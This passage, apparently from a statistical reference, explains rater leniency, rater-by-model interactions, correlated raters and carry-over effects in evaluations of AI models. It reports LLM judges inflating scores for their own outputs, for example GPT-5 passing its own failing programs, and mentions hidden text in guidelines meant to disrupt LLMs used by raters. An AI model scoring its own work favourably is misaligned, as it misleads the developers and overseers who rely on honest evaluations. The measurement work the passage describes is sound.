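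That agreement was partly luck. Changing the group moved each AI model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two neighbouring models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha calculates that changing the group would alter the order of a six-model leaderboard 28% of the time. With the same range of win rates and evenly spaced models, the figure is 86% for ten models and over 99.9% for twenty. These projections assume that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, and six models are too few to test those assumptions well.

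Leniency cancels out in comparisons, so Jha's result concerns the raters' tastes. Differences in taste can also make a lead uncertain without reversing it. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) analysed people's choices between stories by different AI models. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on overall preference in at least 99.9% of resamples of the story pairs. After the analysis also allowed for differences between the people judging, the lead was no longer statistically significant, and having the same people judge more stories would not have solved this.

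### When a correction matters

A correction for leniency is most likely to change a ranking when raters differ a lot, their assignment is unbalanced and the AI models are close. We can combine these conditions in one formula. If leniencies are independent of the assignment and have a standard deviation of σᵤ, the false gap they create between the raw averages of A and B has a standard deviation of:

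σᵤ × √[Σᵣ (share of A's scores from rater r − share of B's scores from rater r)²]

Suppose there are ten raters and σᵤ is 0.5 points. The table leaves random error aside and assumes that leniency follows a bell curve.

| Assignment | Standard deviation of the false gap | Chance of reversing a true lead of 0.2 | Chance of reversing a true lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater gives 10% of each AI model's scores | 0 | 0% | 0% |
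| Five raters each give 15% of A's scores and 5% of B's, and the other five do the reverse | 0.16 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Five raters score only A and the other five score only B | 0.32 | 26% | 6% |

In the first row, the ranking needs no correction, however much the raters differ, though a correction may still be useful for finding unusual raters or comparing scores with a fixed standard. In the second row, a correction is worthwhile for the small lead but hardly matters for the larger one. A correction is most needed in the third row, but the two groups of raters share no AI models, so the developer would first need anchor outputs or some other link between the groups.

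Many leading AI models score so closely that small changes in the data can alter their ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two human votes from a set of Arena data changed which model came first. Those votes were comparisons between models, so rater leniency was not the cause, but if a ratings leaderboard had equally small gaps, a slight imbalance in which raters scored which models could change the order.

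A developer can calculate the formula only if the data record who gave each score. Jha wanted to include HelpSteer2, a widely used set of ratings for training reward models, but it contains only combined scores without rater identities, so its users cannot check whether raters were assigned in a balanced way.

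## What if a rater is lenient towards some models and severe towards others?

Giving every rater the same share of every AI model's outputs removes the effect of leniency only if each rater is equally lenient towards all the models. An LLM judge may favour its own answers, and an expert may rightly reward accuracy that other raters miss. Such differences can change the ranking even when the assignment is perfectly balanced.

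### The rater-by-model interaction

The additive equation needs one more term:

score = μ + q + u + v + e

The new term, v, is the rater-by-model interaction. It is the extra leniency, positive or negative, that a rater shows towards one AI model beyond the rater's general leniency, u. Suppose Ana and Ben have each scored so many outputs from A and B that random error has averaged out:

| Rater | AI model A | AI model B | A's lead |
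|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4 | +0.5 |

Ana's general leniency is +0.75 and Ben's is −0.75. If that were the only difference between them, A would lead by 0.5 in both rows. The rest is the interaction, which is +0.75 for Ana's scores of A and Ben's scores of B, and −0.75 for the other two cells.

The winner now depends on who is on the panel. If a share p of each AI model's scores come from raters like Ana and the rest from raters like Ben, A's lead is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so A wins only if more than a third of the scores come from raters like Ana. Neither fixed rater effects nor asking for comparisons can prevent this, because subtracting one of a rater's scores from the other removes u but leaves the difference between the two values of v.

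If Ana and Ben had each scored only one output from each AI model, we couldn't tell the interaction from random error. Subtracting μ, q and u from a score would leave v + e, and a remainder of 0.75 could be all interaction, all error or a mix of the two. To separate them, each rater has to score several different outputs from each AI model. Scoring one output repeatedly isn't enough, because the rater's reaction to that output stays mixed with their reaction to the AI model. If each rater scores n outputs from each AI model and the typical error is 1 point, the difference between A's lead with Ana and A's lead with Ben has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 2 points for one output and 0.4 for 25.

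An interaction also makes the ranking less certain than you would expect from the number of scores. If the interactions are independent with a standard deviation of σᵥ, and R raters all score both AI models, they contribute σᵥ√(2/R) to the standard error of A's lead. With σᵥ = 0.5, that is 0.41 points for three judges and 0.13 for thirty, however many outputs each judge scores. This matters more for LLM judges, because their panels are usually small and their interactions may be larger. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of student writing, found that interactions involving the writer, who corresponds to the AI model here, had larger variances among AI raters than among human raters. With two tasks and two raters, the scores had a reliability of 0.71 for AI raters and 0.81 for human raters.

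### LLM judges and their own outputs

Self-preference is the best-studied interaction of this kind. An analyst can represent it with a feature that is 1 when the judge wrote the output and 0 otherwise. A judge's random intercept, u, shifts all of its scores. A random slope on the self-preference feature lets the feature's effect differ between judges, so one judge can add a point to the scores of its own outputs while another subtracts one.

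In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve LLMs judge their own and one another's outputs against lists of yes-or-no criteria. For one set of programming problems, software tests had already established which criteria each program failed. GPT-5 wrongly marked as met 38% of the criteria that its own programs had failed, but only about 2% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed.

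Part of that ratio reflects how hard the judging is, since a strong programmer's mistakes tend to be subtle. To check this, the researchers looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and another AI model had failed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the other model, the ratio fell to 5.5, with an interval from 3.1 to 12.8. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) similarly proposes comparing a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for wrong answers from an AI model of similar ability.

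Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that are often subjective. They took each judge's score for each AI model, subtracted a reference score based on the majority vote of five judges, and then subtracted the judge's average deviation, which is its general leniency. The remainder is an estimate of v. When models judged themselves, it was +10.9 on a 100-point scale for Gemma 3 4B, +4.6 for GPT-5 and −2.1 for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 would have ranked first without this bonus, because its reference score was 8 points above the runner-up's. But the AI models in third to sixth place were within 3.5 points of one another, so a bonus as large as GPT-5's could have reordered them.

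A regression on 211,872 of the HealthBench verdicts shows how an average can hide these differences. Its random intercepts for judges and conversations absorb each judge's general leniency and each conversation's difficulty. The coefficient for judging one's own output is indistinguishable from zero. Pombal and colleagues explain that judges who favour themselves and judges who mark themselves down cancel out in a single coefficient, and that the reference vote absorbs some of each judge's leniency. The coefficient also describes only the baseline kind of criterion. The regression has separate terms for other kinds, such as criteria about emergency referrals, where self-preference was stronger. A random slope for each judge would have shown directly how much self-preference varies between judges.

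Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, fitted such a slope. Ten LLMs each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, thirty times, and then all ten scored every selection from 1 to 7. Since nobody wrote any text, no judge could favour its own style. With random intercepts for judges and for the LLMs that made the selections, judges appeared to add 0.18 points to the scores of their own selections (interval 0.13 to 0.23). When the researchers let this effect vary by judge, its average was no longer significant, but its standard deviation between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. The first interval was too narrow for a conclusion about judges in general because it was based on thousands of scores from only ten judges. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over ten judges has a standard error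 of about 0.16.

In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was its own or another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of the selection's true source. Hiding authorship should therefore reduce this bias, but judges may still recognise their own text. Pombal and colleagues tested nine judges for this and found self-preference on the programming problems only when the judge identified the output as its own.

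Differences in how judges use the scale can also look like self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) points out that half a point from a generous judge isn't equivalent to half a point from a strict one, so its main analysis compares ranks. In that study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The judges that gave the best answers were not consistently the most biased.

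The simplest remedy is to leave out each judge's scores of its own outputs. That doesn't deal with favouritism towards related AI models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this favouritism with a panel whose members never score themselves. Using several judges also helps. In the programming data, a majority vote of five judges from different families cut GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 4.2. The ratio didn't fall to 1, partly because the judges tended to pass the same faulty programs.

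### Affinity and disagreement in comparisons

Katoch and colleagues add the interaction to the Bradley-Terry model, alongside the position and length effects described earlier. Their term λ is a judge's affinity for an AI model:

log-odds of judge r choosing A = q_A − q_B + λ_rA − λ_rB + other effects

In the MT-Bench data, the estimated affinity for AI models from the judge's own family was 0.411. A judge with that affinity would choose a model from its own family over an equally good rival 60% of the time. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.80, so they ordered about one pair of AI models in ten differently.

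The affinity estimate warrants caution, partly because it has no confidence interval. Katoch and colleagues also say that GPT-4 judged the comparisons. If one judge makes every comparison, the data alone can't separate its affinity for an AI model from that AI model's quality, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. The correction also raised the estimated quality of the affiliated AI models, whereas removing a bias in their favour should lower it. The corrections for position and length may explain this, but the paper doesn't report each correction's effect separately.

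A separate affinity for every pairing also requires a lot of data. Eighteen judges and 45 AI models make 810 pairings. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* reduces the number by assuming that disagreements follow a few shared patterns. With one pattern, its equation is:

log-odds of judge r choosing A = a_r (q_A − q_B) + d_r (z_A − z_B)

Here a_r is judge r's sensitivity to the consensus, the discrimination parameter from earlier. Each AI model has a hidden property, z, and d_r is how much judge r favors it. One such property requires 18 values of d, one per judge, and 45 of z, one per model. To keep the two terms distinct, the framework requires that d average zero across judges and that z be uncorrelated with q. Without the second term, it becomes the judge-aware framework of Xu and colleagues.

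The researchers illustrate it with a coding expert and two general judges who compare three answers. All three judges are equally sensitive, so their quality scores differ only because of the second term:

| Answer | Expert's score | Each general judge's score | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct but terse | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B, polished but with a fatal bug | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| C, incomplete | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

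The expert chooses A over B 62% of the time and the two general judges each do so 15% of the time, for an average of 31%. A plain Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks B first. The new framework preserves the expert's preference for A, but its consensus also ranks B first. The consensus would favour A only if the panel had at least eight such experts alongside the two general judges.

On real data, the extra term raised the share of held-out Arena votes predicted correctly to 65%, from 58% for both plain Bradley-Terry and the version with sensitivity alone. On an in-house data set, accuracy rose only from 61% to 62%. The framework is less reliable against a large biased source. Adding a source that favoured certain AI models, and that supplied about as many comparisons as all the original judges together, produced an Arena ranking with a correlation of only 0.17 with the original one, though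 this was still better than the 0.03 for plain Bradley-Terry.

### Random slopes for human raters

Early evidence suggested that random intercepts were enough. In *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, Gantt, Kane and White (2020) trained a language model to predict how people judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "someone knew that something happened" implies that it happened. Random intercepts let the model account for each annotator's lean towards certain answers. Random slopes gave each annotator their own version of the network's final layers, so the model could also account for annotators interpreting the same sentences differently.

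The tests used two data sets, one with three possible labels and one with continuous ratings. In the table, 0 is the result of a baseline that ignores the sentences, and 1 is the best possible result for a method that predicts the same answer for everyone.

| Statistical model | Labels, known annotators | Ratings, known annotators | Labels, new annotators | Ratings, new annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
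| No annotator effects | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Random intercepts | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Intercepts and slopes | 1.17 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

Intercepts helped a good deal when the annotators were known, but slopes added no significant improvement. Gantt and colleagues concluded that annotators mostly differed in how they used the response scale. They acknowledged that the underlying network, RoBERTa, might not have captured the features on which interpretations differ. The result could also be due to scarce data, since each annotator supplied only about 75 labels, too few to estimate a personal set of network layers well. People may also agree more about what "knew" implies than about what is offensive.

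Later work on offensive language does find interactions. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four data sets of hateful, toxic or offensive comments, with random intercepts for annotators and comments. In one data set, hateful words raised the offensiveness ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In another, they randomly split the annotators into two similar groups that had rated the same comments, and only about half of the effects they detected appeared in both groups. Some of the others may have narrowly missed the threshold for detection, but a pattern found in one group of annotators shouldn't be assumed to hold in another. Maurer and colleagues couldn't fit random slopes because doing so required too much computation, so their results cover differences linked to recorded characteristics, such as age, and not purely individual ones.

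### Are these differences errors?

Correcting an interaction is easiest to justify when there is a right answer. A program either passes a test or fails it, so GPT-5's higher pass rate for its own faulty programs doesn't reflect a legitimate difference in values. A correction is also justified when the score depends on something the rater was not supposed to consider. Chae and colleagues showed that a false label changes the score of an identical selection, which is hard to defend as a difference of opinion. If a developer trains an AI model on its own judgements, each round of training could also reinforce such a bias if it is left uncorrected.

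The case against correction is that an unusual rater may know more than the others, as the coding expert does, or want something different. Treating every departure from the average as error would then remove the most useful information in the data. Measures of bias can also treat disagreement as error. On HealthBench, "overestimation" means that a judge disagreed with the majority of five LLMs, but the majority isn't necessarily right about tone.

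Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether disagreement between raters is error depends on the task. In counting words, it is error. If guidelines can define the task well but some cases remain ambiguous, as in labelling images, reasonable raters will sometimes disagree. If raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience, as in identifying sexist language, they expect a range of valid answers. Forcing agreement on such a task can make the results useless. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

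Raters can disagree on a subjective task because some answers are careless, not only because they hold different values. Repeating the task helps to distinguish the two, since a real difference should reappear when the same people score new outputs. But a consistent difference may still be a bias, such as self-preference. The term d_r (z_A − z_B) has the same form whether z is technical accuracy, political outlook or resemblance to the judge's own writing, so a developer has to find out what the models with high z have in common and then decide whether it should count.

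### Which result to report

A model's quality is an average over a population of raters, so when raters differ in which models they favour, different populations can rank the models differently. A developer therefore has to say which population the result describes.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk to pairs of AI models and choose between them. Across age groups, an AI model's rank differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked AI models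 were too close to separate. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found that groups of voters often had opposite preferences between the same two AI models, in this data set and in Arena's.

Each participant has an age, an ethnicity and a political affiliation, and any of these could explain a vote. Petrova and colleagues call this a multi-membership design. Since the groups are of different kinds, it is closer to what this reference calls a crossed structure. Their statistical model gives each AI model an overall quality and adds an adjustment for each of the participant's groups. It then weights the groups by their shares of the census population, a method called post-stratification:

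weighted quality of an AI model = Σ (group's share of the population × AI model's quality in that group)

Suppose that Ana's scores are typical of younger people and Ben's of older people, that the panel is half young and half old, and that a quarter of the product's users are young.

| Result | A's lead over B | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| One average over the panel | +0.5 | The differences between raters are errors, or the panel already resembles the population of interest |
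| Average weighted to the users | −0.25 | The differences are legitimate, but the developer must choose one AI model for everyone |
| Separate results by group | +2 for the young, −1 for the old | The differences are legitimate, and the developer can offer different AI models or wants to know who would lose out |

Averaging across raters reduces their errors but doesn't remove them. If one judge on a panel of five gives its own AI model an extra 4.6 points, that model's average is still about 0.9 points too high. When an interaction between rater and model is clearly a bias, it is better to exclude the affected scores or set the interaction term to zero before averaging. When raters differ in knowledge, weighting them to match the user population is a mistake, because a bug is just as serious when most users can't see it. The developer could have experts score correctness and users score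 style.

Weighting works best if the panel includes enough people from every large group. Suppose A's lead varies between raters of the same age with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 25 young and 75 older raters, the weighted lead has a standard error of 0.20. With 90 young and 10 older raters, the standard error rises to 0.48 because the 10 older raters determine three quarters of the result.

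Separate results need still more raters, and group labels capture only some of the disagreement, since people of the same age also disagree. Kraus and Kroll recruited 86 people to resemble the users of a workplace chatbot and asked them which questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Among the 80 who passed an attention check, agreement was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They averaged these people's answers and chose the stricter of two filters. That was a reasonable way to make one decision for everyone, but when raters agree so little, their average is a poor guide to what any particular user would want the filter to block.

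## What if the raters are not independent of one another?

The precision of an average over raters depends on how many separate opinions it includes, and analysts can overcount those opinions in two ways. They may treat 1,000 scores from ten raters as if they came from 1,000 people. Or they may treat the ten raters as ten separate opinions even though one contractor trained them all, or they all asked the same chatbot for help. Analysts can avoid the first mistake by including a leniency term for each rater, provided they know who gave each score. To avoid the second, they need to know what the raters have in common.

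### Many scores from few raters

Suppose ten raters each give 100 scores to one AI model's outputs, with a rater variance of 0.25 and an error variance of 1. The average of these 1,000 scores has a variance of 0.25/10 + 1/1,000 = 0.026, or a standard error of 0.16 points, because it includes only ten raters' leniencies. An analyst who treats the scores as independent would calculate a variance of 1.25/1,000, or a standard error of 0.035 points.

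Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, examined what this does to significance tests. They simulated two AI models that label the same items as human raters do. Model A's labels came straight from the human ratings, and model B's came from the same source with 30% altered at random, so a good test should find that A is closer to people's judgements. The researchers drew the ratings in three ways:

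| Scheme | How it draws ratings | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Raters tracked across items | Draws items, then one set of raters for all of them | Each rater's habits across items |
| Raters drawn separately | Draws items, then a new set of raters for each item | Disagreement about each item, but no rater's habits |
| Batches | Draws batches of items, then items and raters within each batch | The habits of raters who worked on the same batch |

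In the DICES data, 123 people all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers drew raters separately for each item and 0.045 when they tracked raters across items. With only 20% of B's labels altered, 25,000 ratings gave a significant result without tracking, but 50,000 were not enough with tracking.

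The toxicity data contain social media comments in batches of 20, and the same people rated every comment in a batch. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to detect a difference in accuracy. Modelling the batches raised this fivefold to 2,500, and the number of ratings needed rose by the same factor for three of the other seven measures. Pandita and colleagues tested only certain numbers of ratings, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be between twofold and tenfold.

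The tracked scheme requires every rater to have rated every item, so it can't be used on D3code, where 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness. The researchers instead drew raters separately and needed 10,000 ratings to detect a difference in accuracy. That number is probably too low, since drawing raters separately gave lower p-values than the tracked scheme on DICES.

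The penalty may be smaller on a leaderboard where the same people score both AI models. In the simulation, models A and B got separate draws of raters, so differences in rater leniency did not cancel out.

All of this requires persistent rater identifiers, which Pandita and colleagues say public benchmarks often leave out. If a data set lists five anonymous ratings for each item, or restarts its rater numbering with every batch, an analyst can't tell whether two low scores came from one severe person or from two people. The identifier can be a random code instead of a name, but it has to stay the same wherever that person's ratings appear.

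### The effective number of raters

Now suppose the raters' effects are themselves correlated. Let each of J raters have an effect with variance σ², and let any two of these effects have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J²:

variance of the average = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)rσ²] / J² = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)r] / J

For independent raters, it would be σ²/J. The correlated panel is therefore as precise as this many independent raters:

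effective number of raters = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

With ten raters and a correlation of r = 0.3, the effective number of independent raters is 10/3.7, or about 2.7. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r, which is about 3.3 here, so a thousand such raters would provide little more information than ten.

For a ranking, shared taste usually matters more than shared leniency, because leniency shared by the whole pool leaves the order unchanged. A shared taste that favours one AI model makes the rater-by-model interactions correlated. If the interactions have a standard deviation of 0.5, ten raters who score both A and B contribute 0.22 points to the standard error of A's lead when they are independent, and 0.43 when the correlation between raters is 0.3.

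### Guidelines, contractors and discussion

*JABER* (2026) lists shared interfaces and task contexts among the reasons human annotators' judgements may be correlated. Shared guidelines and training can have the same effect. If raters must deduct a point when an answer has no sources, they will all mark down an AI model that rarely cites any. Their agreement then reflects one decision by the person who wrote the rule. That is fine if the developer wants to enforce the rule, but it is poor evidence that users would agree with it.

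A contractor may add other influences that its raters share, such as its own worked examples or a supervisor who rejects unusual scores. Few direct measurements of these effects exist, but a developer could make one by sending the same outputs to several contractors.

Discussion can also make raters' judgments more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper about forecasting, cites earlier research showing that when people see one another's predictions, their opinions can become less diverse and their average less accurate. If raters discuss difficult cases, the developer should save the scores they gave beforehand.

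Raters who have no contact with one another can still make the same mistake because they all lack the same knowledge. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had twelve experts rate teaching videos independently. One video on cell division put DNA replication at the wrong stage. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but an LLM judge caught the error.

### Annotators who use the same AI assistant

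An AI assistant can supply knowledge that raters lack, but it also gives them all the same advice. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowd workers to identify themes in 200 quotes from community conversations, with five workers per quote. Some workers saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When workers did not see the suggestions, 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five workers. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, 38% were chosen by all five.

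The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the majority labels of unassisted annotators, and 0.79 when measured against annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. A developer who evaluates an AI model with labels that the same model helped to produce would be partly measuring its influence on the raters.

More agreement isn't always a bad sign. After Dong and colleagues showed their experts the LLM judge's scores and reasons, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The experts' average error also fell, from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale, although the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments too. When measured against an average of the experts' own unassisted scores, the error fell less, from 0.78 to 0.68. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice could explain some of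 the change.

In these experiments the researchers knew who had seen the AI's suggestions, but often researchers don't know this. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that around 30% of workers used an LLM for a summarisation task, and that asking workers not to use one and adding technical obstacles cut this by about half. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed LLM use, and 14 of those had seen suspiciously similar answers from different workers.

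These figures come from writing tasks, where AI use leaves traces in the text. There are far fewer traces when a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice. Raters do sometimes use LLMs when giving feedback on AI output. The annotation guidelines in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) contain hidden white text meant to disrupt any LLM that a rater pastes them into. The researchers added it after catching an annotator using an LLM in a pilot for comparing AI-written research plans.

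When a developer gives raters AI help, the order of the steps matters. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators submit their labels, preference and explanation before they see an AI-generated comparison, and may then revise them. A developer who keeps both versions can use the first to measure how much raters agree without AI help, and still benefit from any oversights they correct in the second.

### LLM judges with shared ancestry

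Researchers have measured correlation more thoroughly for LLM judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested judges on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on choosing the better of two answers. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used a panel to check product descriptions, with seven AI models that each worked from three different prompts. All three studies apply the formula above to the correlation between judges' errors on individual items:

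| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: LLMs from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight LLMs, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Scarinci and colleagues: seven LLMs, three prompts each | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those 319, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the same kinds of task. But comparing the judges with these panels favours people, because the human majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people shared could not count as an error.

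Shared ancestry explains only part of the correlation, so choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 LLMs on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two LLMs were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate LLMs also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. In Kohli's panel, the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, although they come from different companies.

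The causes of correlated errors are hard to separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports such errors even between LLMs and a different kind of automated judge, and lists literal reading, unstated conventions and shared training among the possible causes.

Wrong reference labels may be another cause of correlated errors. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and three independent judges each pick the truly better answer 96% of the time. They would appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.46, because all three would usually be marked wrong on the bad labels. These figures are not far from those for the three frontier judges of Hossain and colleagues, who were 91% to 93% accurate. Flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among the ten small judges, but those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels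 would affect their correlation much less.

Correlated votes can also make an uncertain lead look statistically significant. Hossain and colleagues drew many sets of 100 comparisons from one category of test questions. In 28% of the sets, a test that counted every judge's vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that counted each comparison once did not. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of sets. Averaging the judges' votes on each comparison before testing avoids this mistake.

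A panel with a higher effective number of independent judges can be less accurate. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three frontier judges from different companies had an effective number of only 1.4 but were right 93.3% of the time.

### Adding a group effect

If the analyst knows which raters share an influence, the statistical model can include it:

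score = μ + q + u + g + e

Here g is the effect of the rater's group, such as a contractor, a guideline version or a family of LLM judges, and u is now the rater's difference from that group's average. If g has variance σ²_g and u has variance σ²ᵤ, the leniencies of two raters in the same group have a correlation of σ²_g / (σ²_g + σ²ᵤ). For a label that Ana and Ben produced together, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the group part is 0.6 times the effect of Ana's contractor plus 0.4 times that of Ben's.

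With equal numbers of raters in each group, the variance of the panel's average is σ²_g divided by the number of groups plus σ²ᵤ divided by the number of raters. Suppose σ²_g is 0.3 and σ²ᵤ is 0.7, so that raters from the same contractor have a correlation of 0.3:

| Ten raters from | Variance of the average | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| One contractor | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Two contractors | 0.22 | 4.5 |
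| Five contractors | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| Ten contractors | 0.10 | 10 |

Spreading the same ten people over more contractors helps far more than hiring extra people from one.

A group effect also improves the estimates for raters with few scores. Their estimated leniency shrinks towards the average for their own contractor, which is a better guess than the average for all raters. If a contractor's raters favour a particular AI model, the analyst also needs a group-by-model interaction, because the group effect g covers only general leniency.

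Grouping judges by family accounts for only part of the correlation between their errors. In the panel of Scarinci and colleagues, the error correlation was 0.53 between different prompts for the same AI model and 0.34 between different AI models. At a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number of similar AI models would provide only as much information as 1/0.34, or 2.9, independent judges. A family effect can represent the difference between 0.53 and 0.34, but not the 0.34 that all the families share.

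### Why two or three groups are too few

The number of groups, not the number of scores, limits how well we can estimate σ_g. With two contractors there is only one difference to learn from, even if each employs a thousand raters. Suppose the analyst knows each group's effect exactly, the effects follow a bell curve, and their observed standard deviation is 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is then:

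| Groups | 95% interval for σ_g |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 to 16 |
| 3 | 0.26 to 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.40 to 0.67 |

An upper limit of 16 is absurd on a seven-point scale. In practice, underestimating the group variance may do more harm, because software often estimates it as zero. Suppose two contractors each supply five raters, and the true values are σ_g = 0.3 and σᵤ = 0.5. Even if the analyst knows σᵤ and every rater's leniency, the estimate of σ_g will be zero about 45% of the time. The analysis would then treat the raters as independent although they are not.

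With so few groups, fixed group effects are usually better. The analyst can then compare these two contractors but cannot predict how a third would score. If every rater already has a fixed effect, a fixed group effect adds nothing, because the data cannot separate the two. A Bayesian analysis can use a prior distribution to rule out values like 16, but its answer will depend heavily on that prior, so the analyst should try several priors.

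Groups can also overlap completely. If one contractor used only the old guidelines and the other used only the new ones, no analysis can separate the contractor's effect on the scores from that of the guidelines. Having each contractor apply both versions to some of the same outputs would separate the two effects. The same difficulty arises when guidelines change between rounds.

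## How can a statistical model let a rater's effect carry over into later scores?

Suppose a pupil has Ms Shaw in first grade and Mr Reed in second grade, and takes a test at the end of each year. The second score depends on Mr Reed's teaching and perhaps also on what the pupil learned from Ms Shaw. An analyst who leaves her out of the model may credit or blame Mr Reed for her work. The same problem can arise when different people score one output in successive rounds. If Ben sees Ana's generous first score before he gives his own, some of her leniency may end up in his score.

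Education researchers handle this by assigning the second score to both teachers. McCaffrey and Lockwood (2011), in *Missing Data in Value-Added Modeling of Teacher Effects*, call this a sequential multi-membership model, because the pupil belongs to the teachers one after another. When two raters produce a label together, their weights usually sum to 1. In this model, the current teacher gets a weight of 1, and each earlier teacher gets a weight of α, the persistence parameter, which is the fraction of that teacher's effect that remains in the later score.

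### Carry-over and stability

Researchers use the word "persistence" for two different things, which Page, San Martín and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Dynamic, Cohort-Varying Value-Added Models*, set apart. One is the accumulation of past teachers' or schools' effects in the later scores of the same pupils. The other is whether a school remains as effective when it takes in a new cohort. For raters, these are carry-over and stability:

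| | Carry-over | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is Ana's leniency in round 1 still present when Ben scores the same output in round 2? | Is Ana as lenient in round 2 as she was in round 1? |
| What stays the same | The output | The rater |
| Measure | The persistence parameter, α | The correlation between raters' leniencies in the two rounds |

A rater's leniency can be stable without carrying over, or carry over without being stable. Suppose Ana is lenient by 0.5 points in both rounds, but Ben rescores the outputs she scored in round 1 without using her scores. Her leniency is stable, but none of it carries over. If Ana instead becomes strict in round 2 and Ben copies her round 1 scores, her old leniency carries over completely even though it wasn't stable. The size of α is therefore no evidence of how consistent raters are.

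### Zero, complete, variable and generalized persistence

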